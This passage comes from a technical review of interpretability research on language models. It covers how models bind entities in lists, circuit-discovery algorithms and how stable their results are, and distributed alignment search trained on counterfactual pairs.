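where Φ̄ is the upper tail of the normal distribution. With d = 4σ this is about 2%, and with d = 2σ it is about 16%, so a modest amount of crowding causes many more errors. The same work clarifies what a "position" counts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When asked about such a person, three models were in a state closer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place in at least 96% of cases.

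In the middle of the list, the mechanism that took over depended on the answer's position within its group. One of the tasks uses sentences like "John performed rock music on the piano". When the question asked for the person, the reflexive mechanism accounted for most of the remaining behavior, as expected if information can't travel backwards. The lexical mechanism did so when the question asked for the instrument, and both contributed when it asked for the kind of music.

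The signals also affected each other. When a name pointed to a group near the copied position, the name had more influence than usual and the position had less. A name had less influence when it pointed near the reflexive target.

The 20% is how often the model follows position when the experiment makes the place, the name and the pointer lead to different groups. In an ordinary list, all three lead to the same group, so the figure doesn't mean that the model uses position for a fifth of its ordinary answers or gets the rest wrong. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues let the positional signal agree with one of the others, Gemma consistently gave the answer both signals pointed to.

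A list of 20 groups is also a longer text, so length alone might have blurred the positions. But padding lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler to the length of a 20-group list changed the results little, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

### A shared prediction, and how to split it

The four-group pair doesn't rule out one rival explanation, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out. The model would output "pie" after the swap if the site held a pointer to "pie", but also if it already held the finished answer. Without a further test, the apparent reflexive mechanism might just be the model's answer, copied after the model had already computed it.

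They solved this by making the counterfactual's answer a word that doesn't occur in the original. In the example, Ann loves cod instead of pie, and everything else stays the same.

| What the final token holds | Output with "pie" | Output with "cod" |
|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | jam | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale | ale |
| A pointer to the counterfactual's answer | pie | no word to point to |
| The counterfactual's answer itself | pie | cod |
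| Nothing the output uses | tea | tea |

They ran this test on Gemma with questions whose answer comes at the start of its group, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. At the layer before retrieval, the model relied on the blurred positional signal instead of producing the absent word, which is consistent with a pointer whose target is missing.

The model might also hold the finished answer but block any word that isn't in the list. To rule this out, they repeated the swap one layer later, when the model has already fetched its answer. This time the model produced the absent word, so nothing after that layer blocks such words. This control could miss a check inside the retrieval layer itself, but a step that looks for a word in the list and returns it only if it is there would be hard to tell from following a pointer.

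They also tested the pointer without changing any words. They kept the answer in the original list but blocked the final token from attending to it. Patching before retrieval then failed to produce the answer, while patching one layer later succeeded.

The repaired pairs also helped in choosing where to patch. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) used them on models that the original study hadn't covered. In Gemma-3 4B, a swap at layer 24 looks almost entirely reflexive on the ordinary pairs. On the pairs with an absent answer, the same swap always returns the counterfactual's answer, so the model has already retrieved that answer by layer 24. Enouen and Galhotra therefore patched layer 23. Someone using only the ordinary pairs could have patched one layer too late and reported a strong reflexive mechanism.

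### Combining the three causal models

None of the three causal models describes the network well by itself. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, had already found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add X, Y and Z perfectly, but every informative hypothesis about its intermediate layers, such as "this site holds X+Y", was only partly accurate.

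One proposal is to assign different inputs to different causal models. In its example, the network adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and sums all three at once if X is larger. A trivial model whose only variable is the final total would be right on every input, but it would not explain how the network computes that total. Each hypothesis's *strength*, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model, is therefore reported alongside its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one combination covered 88% of them with a perfect IIA, while the models it combined each covered less than half. Some of that gain comes from selection, since the algorithm gives each model the inputs on which it already does well.

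Gur-Arieh and colleagues took over the idea of combining models but not the division of inputs. In their version, all three mechanisms contribute to every answer. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the copied position, name and pointer pick out in the original list. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

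The positional term is a bell curve centred on the copied position, so neighbouring groups get some of its weight. The lexical and reflexive terms each add weight to a single group. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in a list of n groups:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

With 20 groups, this leaves 44 numbers to learn: one positional weight, 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, and α, β and γ. They ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices and averaged the model's output probabilities within each combination. They then fitted the weights to these averages, using 70% of the combinations, and split the rest between validation and testing.

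The scores below are for Gemma-2 2B on the music task. They use Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

| Causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
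| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the main comparison, the full model averages 0.95 and exact position averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading probability evenly. This makes the older view look worse than it needs to, because a model that puts all its probability on one group scores nothing for a near miss, while an even spread always partly overlaps with the right distribution. If position is allowed to blur, position alone averages about 0.76. The rows that remove one term are better evidence for three mechanisms. Removing the lexical term hardly matters when the answer comes first in its group but lowers the score by 0.19 when it comes last, and removing the reflexive term has the opposite pattern.

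The causal model predicts only how the probability divides among the candidates in the list, averaged over 150 swaps. It could match that average closely and still be wrong about many single prompts, so the 0.95, which the paper's abstract calls "95% agreement", does not mean that the model predicts 95% of individual answers.

### How general the result is

The study covers ten tasks and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine models on two of the tasks, but only Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. It fitted the full causal model only to those two models, on two tasks each, with scores between 0.92 and 0.96. The pattern of strong ends and a weak middle appeared throughout, and it held when each group in a list had a randomly chosen phrasing, such as "was left in box" or "ended up in box".

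To get closer to ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. Gemma's mix of mechanisms stayed much the same through a tenfold increase in length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the very first group. They suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

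The filler is harmless because the researchers chose sentences with no people or objects to keep track of. Each name and food occurs in only one group, each group states one fact, and a single question comes at the end. In real prose, Tim might love tea, own a dog and later give up tea. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier studies do not establish what happens when each entity has several relations across several sentences. It proposes that models then use something like a grid, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

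Enouen and Galhotra later reused the pairs and found the same mechanisms in other models, but in different proportions. They tested 22 models on all 29 combinations of task and question type from the original study. Thirteen use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a standard way of encoding how far apart two tokens are, the same way in every layer. The other nine are hybrids, which encode position differently in different layers. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 standard models, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism led in all nine hybrids. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had studied only standard models, so their description of the mix as a "universal strategy" was premature.

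To find the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that differed only in design. Restricting some layers to nearby text made little consistent difference. Also removing position encoding from the layers that see the whole text cut the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones by about half, from 0.30 to 0.14 in one set of models. The model without position encoding in those layers was also much better at returning several values stored under one key, scoring 80.8 against 35.0. But it was worse at picking one key from four that shared half their words, scoring 57.4 against 84.6, which is the sort of mistake a model that finds things by content should make.

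Across the 22 models, between 6.5% and 43% of answers matched neither the original answer nor any mechanism's prediction. If many of these were near misses caused by a blurred positional signal, as in Gemma-2 2B, the ratios understate the role of position. In Gemma-4 12B, 40% of swaps also had no effect, so the patched tokens may not hold most of that model's binding information.

Training data also affects which mechanism a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text lists of up to eight objects and found, using the same intervention, that it relied almost entirely on position. After further training in which pictures replaced some of the lists, it relied mainly on content. Its accuracy on text lists longer than any it had trained on rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. An object's place in a picture gives no information about the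 answer, which would explain why the model stopped relying on position.

But the two follow-ups disagree about Qwen2.5. Buzeta and colleagues report that lexical influence is about 1.2 times as large as positional influence, while Enouen and Galhotra found that the 7-billion-parameter version gives positional answers more than twice as often as lexical ones. The choice of tasks could explain much of this gap. Enouen and Galhotra pooled all 29 combinations and found that the proportions vary widely from one to another, with a strong lexical bias when the question is which box holds an object.

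Even the wording around the list may change the mix of mechanisms. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which someone removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, the removal also affected other boxes, depending on their place in the text, much like the blurring of positions in long lists. This effect largely disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples.

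## How the discovered circuit changes with the inputs

If the wording of a prompt can change the mix of mechanisms a model uses, it can also change which parts of the network a researcher identifies as responsible for a task. These parts and their connections form a *circuit*. Researchers now usually find circuits with algorithms that process hundreds of input pairs, and several studies from 2026 measured how much the result depends on those pairs. Some conclude from the variation that a model uses different circuits for different inputs, while others conclude that the algorithms can return many different lists of connections for the same mechanism.

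### Where the pair enters the calculation

Discovery algorithms treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An *edge* connects a component to any later component that reads its output from the residual stream. Pythia-1.4b, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, has 80,581 edges. The algorithms search for a small set of edges that can still do the task when all the others carry activations from the counterfactual run.

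An algorithm called ACDC tests edges one at a time. Let p with subscript C be the output probabilities when the edges in a set C respond to the original input and all other edges carry values from the counterfactual run. Let p with subscript N be the output probabilities of the intact network. ACDC starts with every edge in C and removes an edge e if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p_{C\setminus e}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p_C) < \tau$$

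KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) write the rule without the second term. But their finished circuits have divergences more than a hundred times larger than τ, so the threshold must apply to the change in divergence from each removal.

Testing every edge separately is slow, so many studies use *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which estimates the effects of all the swaps together. Suppose an edge carries a single number a, and let m be a measure of the answer, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The algorithm moves from the counterfactual's token embeddings to the original's in K equal steps. At each step it records the gradient g, which is how fast m changes with a. The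 score is

$$\text{score} = \big[a(o) - a(c)\big]\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

Real edges carry vectors, so the algorithm adds up the scores of each vector's entries. It then averages each edge's total over all pairs and keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero.

If an edge carries the same value on both inputs, the bracketed difference is zero and the edge can't enter the circuit, even if the network depends on it. ACDC would drop it too, because swapping the values changes nothing. For example, suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the counterfactual is "The Colosseum is in the city of". An edge that carries only the information that the answer should be a city then scores zero. That edge can score highly if the counterfactual is instead "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", but an edge that carries only the identity of the tower now scores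 zero. The two circuits would differ, although both describe the same run on the same prompt.

The pair matters again when researchers grade the finished circuit. The usual measure of faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(C) is the measure with everything outside C taken from the counterfactual run, m(∅) is its value with every edge taken from that run, and m(N) is its value in the intact network. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 means that it does no better than the counterfactual baseline. Scores can fall outside this range.

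To compare two circuits, researchers often report their *edge overlap*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits are the same size and each shares two-thirds of its edges with the other, their overlap is 0.5.

### Changing only the counterfactual

Protein language models predict missing amino acids in much the same way as other language models predict missing words. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how they recognise repeats. They gave a model called ESM-3 proteins in which a segment appears twice, hid one amino acid in one copy, and asked the model to fill it in. The model can do this by looking at the other copy, so the counterfactual spoils that copy. They compared four ways of doing so, shown here on four letters of a repeat:

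| Change to the other copy | LSFY becomes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every amino acid with the one most similar in evolution | IAYF | The general chemical character |
| Replace half of the segment with the least similar amino acids | DWPD | The other half of the segment |
| Shuffle the segment | GARF | The overall composition |
| Mask the segment | four blanks | Only the length |

For each method of making counterfactuals, Pomerants and colleagues ranked attention heads and whole MLPs with a version of EAP-IG and looked for the smallest set that reached 85% faithfulness. Similar substitutions gave the smallest circuits for repeats with mutations and tied with half-replaced segments for exact repeats. The circuits found with similar substitutions lay largely inside those found by the other methods, and circuits found with one kind of counterfactual stayed about as faithful when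 tested with another. They conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it captures.

One likely reason for the smaller circuits is that substituting a similar amino acid changes little besides the amino acid's identity, so components that respond to broad chemical type have nearly the same activation on both inputs and get low scores. The choice of counterfactual mattered somewhat more for individual neurons. Of the neurons found with similar substitutions, 83% reappeared with shuffling, but only 74% of those that respond to biological categories did.

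All four methods remove the same information, the match between the two copies, so their agreement isn't very surprising. Zhang and Nanda's two ways of changing the names in indirect object identification (IOI) removed different information and picked out different heads.

Replacing the counterfactuals with unrelated text is a harsher change. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tried this with a method that compares two sets of prompts instead of patching matched pairs. The aim is to suppress a behaviour such as toxicity. The method uses sparse autoencoder features and draws an edge between features in neighbouring layers if they are active together and point in similar directions. Each edge e then gets the score

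$$S(e) = P(e \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(e \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

where P is the share of prompts on which the edge appears. The 30 edges with the highest scores form the circuit. For each layer, the method averages the directions of the circuit's features into a vector, which it uses to push the model away from the behaviour.

Saadatinia and colleagues tested how much the contrast prompts matter by replacing them while keeping the target prompts fixed. They also redrew both sets at random. The table compares each result with the original circuit in Gemma-2 2B. Vector similarity is 1 when the steering vectors point the same way. The reduction is the drop in the average probability of toxicity or of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

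| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New set from the same source | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
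| Both sets redrawn | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

The circuits have 30 edges each, so an overlap of 0.07 means they share only four, yet steering still reduced toxicity. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions. Ordinary text lacks that format, so subtracting it doesn't remove the format's features, and the score can't isolate sycophancy.

The toxicity results don't show that very different edge lists describe one mechanism. Many interventions seem to lower toxicity, so two circuits that both do it needn't have much in common. In a separate test, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the learned features with a random projection and still reduced toxicity in Gemma by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. Sycophancy is a more demanding test, and there edge overlap was a poor guide to whether the effect survived. Overlap was about 0.2 both for the new contrast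 set, which nearly eliminated the effect, and for the redrawn sets, which preserved it.

### Changing the wording, the words or the difficulty

Rephrasing a task changes the original input and usually the counterfactual as well. Researchers can't attribute a different circuit to the new wording until they know how much circuits vary when the wording stays the same.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured this by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000 and running discovery on each. They trace some of the variation to the EAP-IG formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that happens during that step:

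$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\big[a_{k+1} - a_k\big]$$

Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 1 during the second, while the gradient is 10 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 5 = 5, even though the activation changed only when it no longer affected the answer. CEAP multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds the results, which gives 10 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Across GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks, the circuits that CEAP found in different samples overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, so some of the instability comes from the scoring.

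Wu and colleagues think wording has a deeper effect. They took 1,000 prompts that test subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They also saw separate circuits for different templates in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. Since a task can be phrased in endless ways, they argue that finding one comprehensive circuit for it may be impossible.

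This evidence is mainly edge scores and overlap, which don't show whether a circuit from one template would work on another. Circuits for single prompts are also hard to evaluate. In one case, a circuit with 31 edges was reasonably faithful, with an error of 0.27, but adding more edges raised the error to about 80. Wu and colleagues explain that such extreme values occur when the full network hardly distinguishes the original from the counterfactual, because the formula for faithfulness then divides by a number close to zero.

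Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits work on other wordings. They call the usual approach "hypothesis-driven" because averaging scores over a dataset assumes that the model handles every example the same way. Researchers rarely state this hypothesis, and it is much vaguer than a causal model.

They first showed that a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box questions reached only 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box questions, where the box circuit scored 0.60. About 28% of its edges were in both specialised circuits, 15% were only in the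 addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. Someone who looked only at faithfulness could have mistaken this combined circuit for a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant and 200 to test it, and always kept the top 5% of edges. For 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether a circuit from one was about as faithful on the other as that variant's own circuit:

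| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is more difficult to interpret, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything an easier variant needs. In the protein study, the circuit for repeats with mutations worked fully on exact repeats, but circuits for exact repeats fell short on repeats with mutations.

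The totals mostly reflect the box questions, which account for 101 of the 136 pairs. Variants of the box questions include ones about different places in a list of eight. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first place scored 0.93 on questions about that place but 0.27 on questions about the last. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' result that models find the answer differently at different places in a list.

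Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure if the loss in faithfulness exceeded a noise estimate based on resampling the test prompts. That estimate doesn't include how much faithfulness a second circuit, found on new prompts from the *same* variant, would have lost. Small losses could therefore come from the discovery process.

### Different edges, same mechanism

Makou and colleagues designed their study to measure that kind of variation. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other random words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. For the counterfactual, they replaced the repeated five words with random ones. Across conditions, they changed only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They ran ACDC on three independent samples for each of these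 five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation was present even when frequency stayed the same. This small difference, along with the larger circuits for rare words in the four bigger models, had at first made the circuits appear specialised.

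Makou and colleagues then looked at edges that appeared in only one band's circuits. These edges could not do the task at all by themselves, but when added to the core of edges common to all five conditions, they improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Only 1–2% of these single-band edges appeared in all three samples from their band. A larger core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Interchange interventions also showed that the model could use activations from one band in place of those from another.

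These tests might miss real differences, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network must copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised association. In six networks, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the discovery procedure detected the difference in both the circuits' edges and their performance. This control makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing.

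Transfer wasn't perfect, however. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common ones, while circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. On subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which supports their explanation. Still, under Rai and colleagues' criterion, a gap like this could well count as transfer in only one direction. Part of the disagreement is over how much accuracy can be lost in transfer before the claim of "one mechanism" fails.

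The remaining differences between results come largely from what the studies changed. Replacing common words with rare ones in a copying task doesn't change the algorithm, whereas a new sentence structure or an extra person may require another step. The results agree where the tasks are most alike. For example, all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants in the study by Rai and colleagues transferred in both directions. Wu and colleagues and Makou and colleagues both tested Pythia-160M on subject–verb agreement, but their results can both be right because one group varied the templates and measured overlap, while the other varied the nouns' frequency and measured transfer.

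### What overlap, transfer and removal can show

The view that different inputs trigger different circuits rests mainly on edge overlap, and the view that different edge lists describe one mechanism mainly on transfer. A third measure is how much the network's performance drops when researchers remove the circuit.

| Measure | What a high value can mean | What a low value can mean |
|---|---|---|
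| Edge overlap | The inputs use the same mechanism, or different mechanisms that share general-purpose parts | The mechanisms differ, or the algorithm chose among equally good edges |
| Transfer of faithfulness | The circuit covers both kinds of input, perhaps with a separate mechanism for each | The second kind needs something else, or the circuit was too small |
| Damage after removal | The network needs these parts, perhaps for everything it does | The parts don't matter, or others can take over |

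Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show why high overlap between circuits isn't enough to establish a shared mechanism, even when it looks like strong evidence that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. They studied six tasks in five models and found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, made up of the top 10% of heads and whole MLPs. The components that appeared in at least half of these circuits covered a median of 89% of each circuit.

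But the same components also appeared across tasks. The average overlap between the circuits of two different tasks was 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Many of the shared components were MLPs, which made up more than 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. The discovery method changed the circuit even more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG and a related method found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

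When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons, the pattern reversed. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. The same model can therefore appear to use one circuit or many, depending on whether the researcher analyzes whole MLPs or individual neurons.

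Transfer scores also depend on the size of the units that the evaluation keeps. If a circuit includes one edge from an attention head, some evaluations keep every edge that leaves that head. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit may therefore appear to transfer because the evaluation added edges that the discovery algorithm left out.

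In Rai and colleagues' results, overlap was only a rough guide to transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer, so overlap could hardly have predicted whether a pair would transfer one way or both.

### A test that could decide

A better test would begin by finding several circuits of equal size for each wording, each from an independent sample. Differences between wordings would count only if they were larger than the differences among circuits for the same wording. The researcher would then remove from the full network the edges that appear reliably for one wording but not for the other. If the mechanisms differ, performance should drop much more on the first wording. If the edges are interchangeable extras, it should drop about equally on both wordings or on neither. Backup components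 could still hide some of the damage, so removing edges isn't conclusive on its own.

Swapping activations between wordings would give the most direct evidence of whether the model uses the same mechanism for both. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads carry a pointer to the repeated name. A researcher could take the original sentence in one wording and a counterfactual in another wording that puts the repeated name in the other position, then copy the heads' output from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the heads carry the same pointer in both wordings, the model should switch to the other name about as reliably as it does when the wording stays the same. The four pairs of IOI variants in which neither circuit transferred would be good test cases, because the case for separate mechanisms is strongest there.

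Even if a swap fails, the model may still use the same algorithm in a different place for each wording, as it may do for the lookback pointers in the two sets of stories. To test this, the researcher would have to find the site separately for each wording and then check whether the same causal model predicts the results of swaps at both sites. If it does, the model uses different circuits for the two wordings but the same algorithm.

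## Counterfactual pairs as training data for locating variables

Searching for a site by hand, separately for each wording, would take a great many swaps. A language model has dozens of layers and a residual stream at every token, and any part of any of these vectors might hold the variable. Researchers therefore use an optimizer to search, with counterfactual pairs as its training examples. They use the causal model to label each pair with the output that should follow the swap, and the optimizer adjusts the site until the patched network gives that output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers state the algorithm first and then look for its variables.

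The choice of pairs matters even more here than in a test at a fixed site, because a poorly chosen set can lead the search to the wrong site and then give that site a perfect score.

### Why the site may be a direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in a vector instead of individual units. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, Geiger and colleagues explain why with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return true only if both are 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

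$$H_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad \text{output} = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

A positive network output means true. The causal model keeps the two inputs in separate variables, and a researcher might guess that H₁ holds x₁. If the original input is (0, 1) and the counterfactual is (1, 1), swapping x₁ in the causal model changes its input to (1, 1), so it outputs true. But copying H₁ from the network's counterfactual run into its original run gives an output of −0.26, which means false.

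The network represents its inputs separately, but not in single units. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 moves the hidden vector by (0.94, 0.34), a direction 20° from the H₁ axis. If the researcher rotates the axes by 20°, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the network's output matches the causal model's on every pair.

This makes a large difference in trained networks too. On the hierarchical equality task, a search through groups of neighbouring units reached an IIA of only 0.60 for the model with both E and F, while DAS reached 1.00.

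### One training step

Let h with subscript o be the activation at the site on the original input, and h with subscript c the activation on the counterfactual. DAS learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap replaces only the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

$$\tilde h = h_o + R R^{\top}(h_c - h_o)$$

The label is the output of the causal model 𝒜 after the matching swap of the variable V. DAS looks for the R that makes this label as probable as possible over the whole set of pairs D:

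$$\min_R \sum_{(o,c)\in D} -\log p_N\big(\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow c}(o)\;\big|\;o,\ h_o \to \tilde h\big)$$

Geiger's course slides illustrate a training step with the carry example, in which 17+25 is the original and 30+47 is the counterfactual:

1. The causal model's output without the carry, 32, is the label.
2. The network runs on both sums, and the researcher saves the activation at the site each time.
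3. The swap replaces the part of the original activation along the current directions, which start out random. The remaining layers finish the calculation and return, say, 98.
4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched network gave to 32.
5. The optimizer works out how a small turn of each direction would change this loss, and turns them all slightly the right way.

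The network's own weights stay frozen, so the search can't teach it addition. It can only choose which part of the activation to replace.

The tiny network with two inputs has only one angle to learn, so it is easy to see how different pairs affect the search. The outputs below, for the direction meant to hold x₁, follow from simple arithmetic. Both outputs should be positive.

| Angle of the direction | Original (0, 1), counterfactual (1, 1) | Original (1, 1), counterfactual (1, 0) |
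|---|---|---|
| 0° (the unit H₁) | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 32.5° | 0.15 | −0.22 |

Training on the pair in the middle column turns the direction from 0° towards 20° and then past it. The loss keeps falling as the output grows, so a search trained on this pair alone would settle at 32.5°, where the direction also carries part of x₂. The pair in the right-hand column reveals the error because x₁ is 1 in both inputs, so swapping x₁ should not change the output. The search needs pairs in which the variable stays the same while something else changes, because without them the loss does not penalize a direction that also carries other information.

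Even all 16 possible pairs don't determine the angle exactly. Anything between about 14° and 23° gives a perfect IIA.

### Masks over fixed features

A researcher who already has a list of features can learn which of them to swap instead of learning new directions. The features may be single units, principal components or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature i gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the patched feature is a mixture:

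$$\tilde f_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(o) + m_i\,f_i(c)$$

The optimizer adjusts the masks using the same labels and the same loss. During training, a schedule pushes each mask towards 0 or 1, so by the end every feature is either swapped or left alone. The slides call this desiderata-based masking (DBM).

DAS also requires someone to choose the number of directions, k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents Boundless DAS, which replaces a manual search over k by learning both a rotation and a mask that sets how many of the rotated dimensions to swap. A larger k gives the optimizer more freedom, which can help or hurt.

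### What a multiple-choice pair teaches

Suppose a prompt states that a box is blue, asks for its colour, and offers "A. red" and "B. blue", so the answer is B. One hypothesis is that the network first finds the *position* of the right option, here the second, and later looks up the letter at that position. The table shows three counterfactuals and what the patched network should return for each if the site holds the position, the letter itself, or nothing the output uses.

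| Counterfactual options | What changes | Site holds the position | Site holds the letter | Idle site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X. blue, Y. red | Order and letters | A | X | B |
| A. blue, B. red | Order only | A | A | B |
| X. red, Y. blue | Letters only | B | Y | B |

When both the answer's position and its letter change, the counterfactual's answer is the first option, X. Copying its position into the original selects the original's first option, A, while copying its letter gives X. The expected output therefore depends on whether the site encodes the position or the letter.

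Pairs that change only the order can't distinguish the position from the letter, because swapping either one gives A. An optimizer meant to find the position could select the site that holds the finished letter and still get a perfect score. Pairs that change only the letters keep the position the same, so the label is always the original answer, and an optimizer can satisfy every pair by swapping nothing. But these pairs do penalise a site that holds the letter. A training set with both kinds therefore separates swapping the position from swapping the letter and from swapping nothing, which neither kind does alone.

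The three counterfactuals still leave some doubt. The box is blue in all of them, so a site that holds the correct *colour* behaves like one that plays no role. Also, with only two answer options, a disturbed network can switch to only one other answer, so four options are better.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* uses this design for one of its tasks. The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for causal variables, in which a method has to find a given variable in a given model. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit addition, simple four-option questions about an object's colour, easy four-option school science questions, and questions about cities from RAVEL, an older benchmark.

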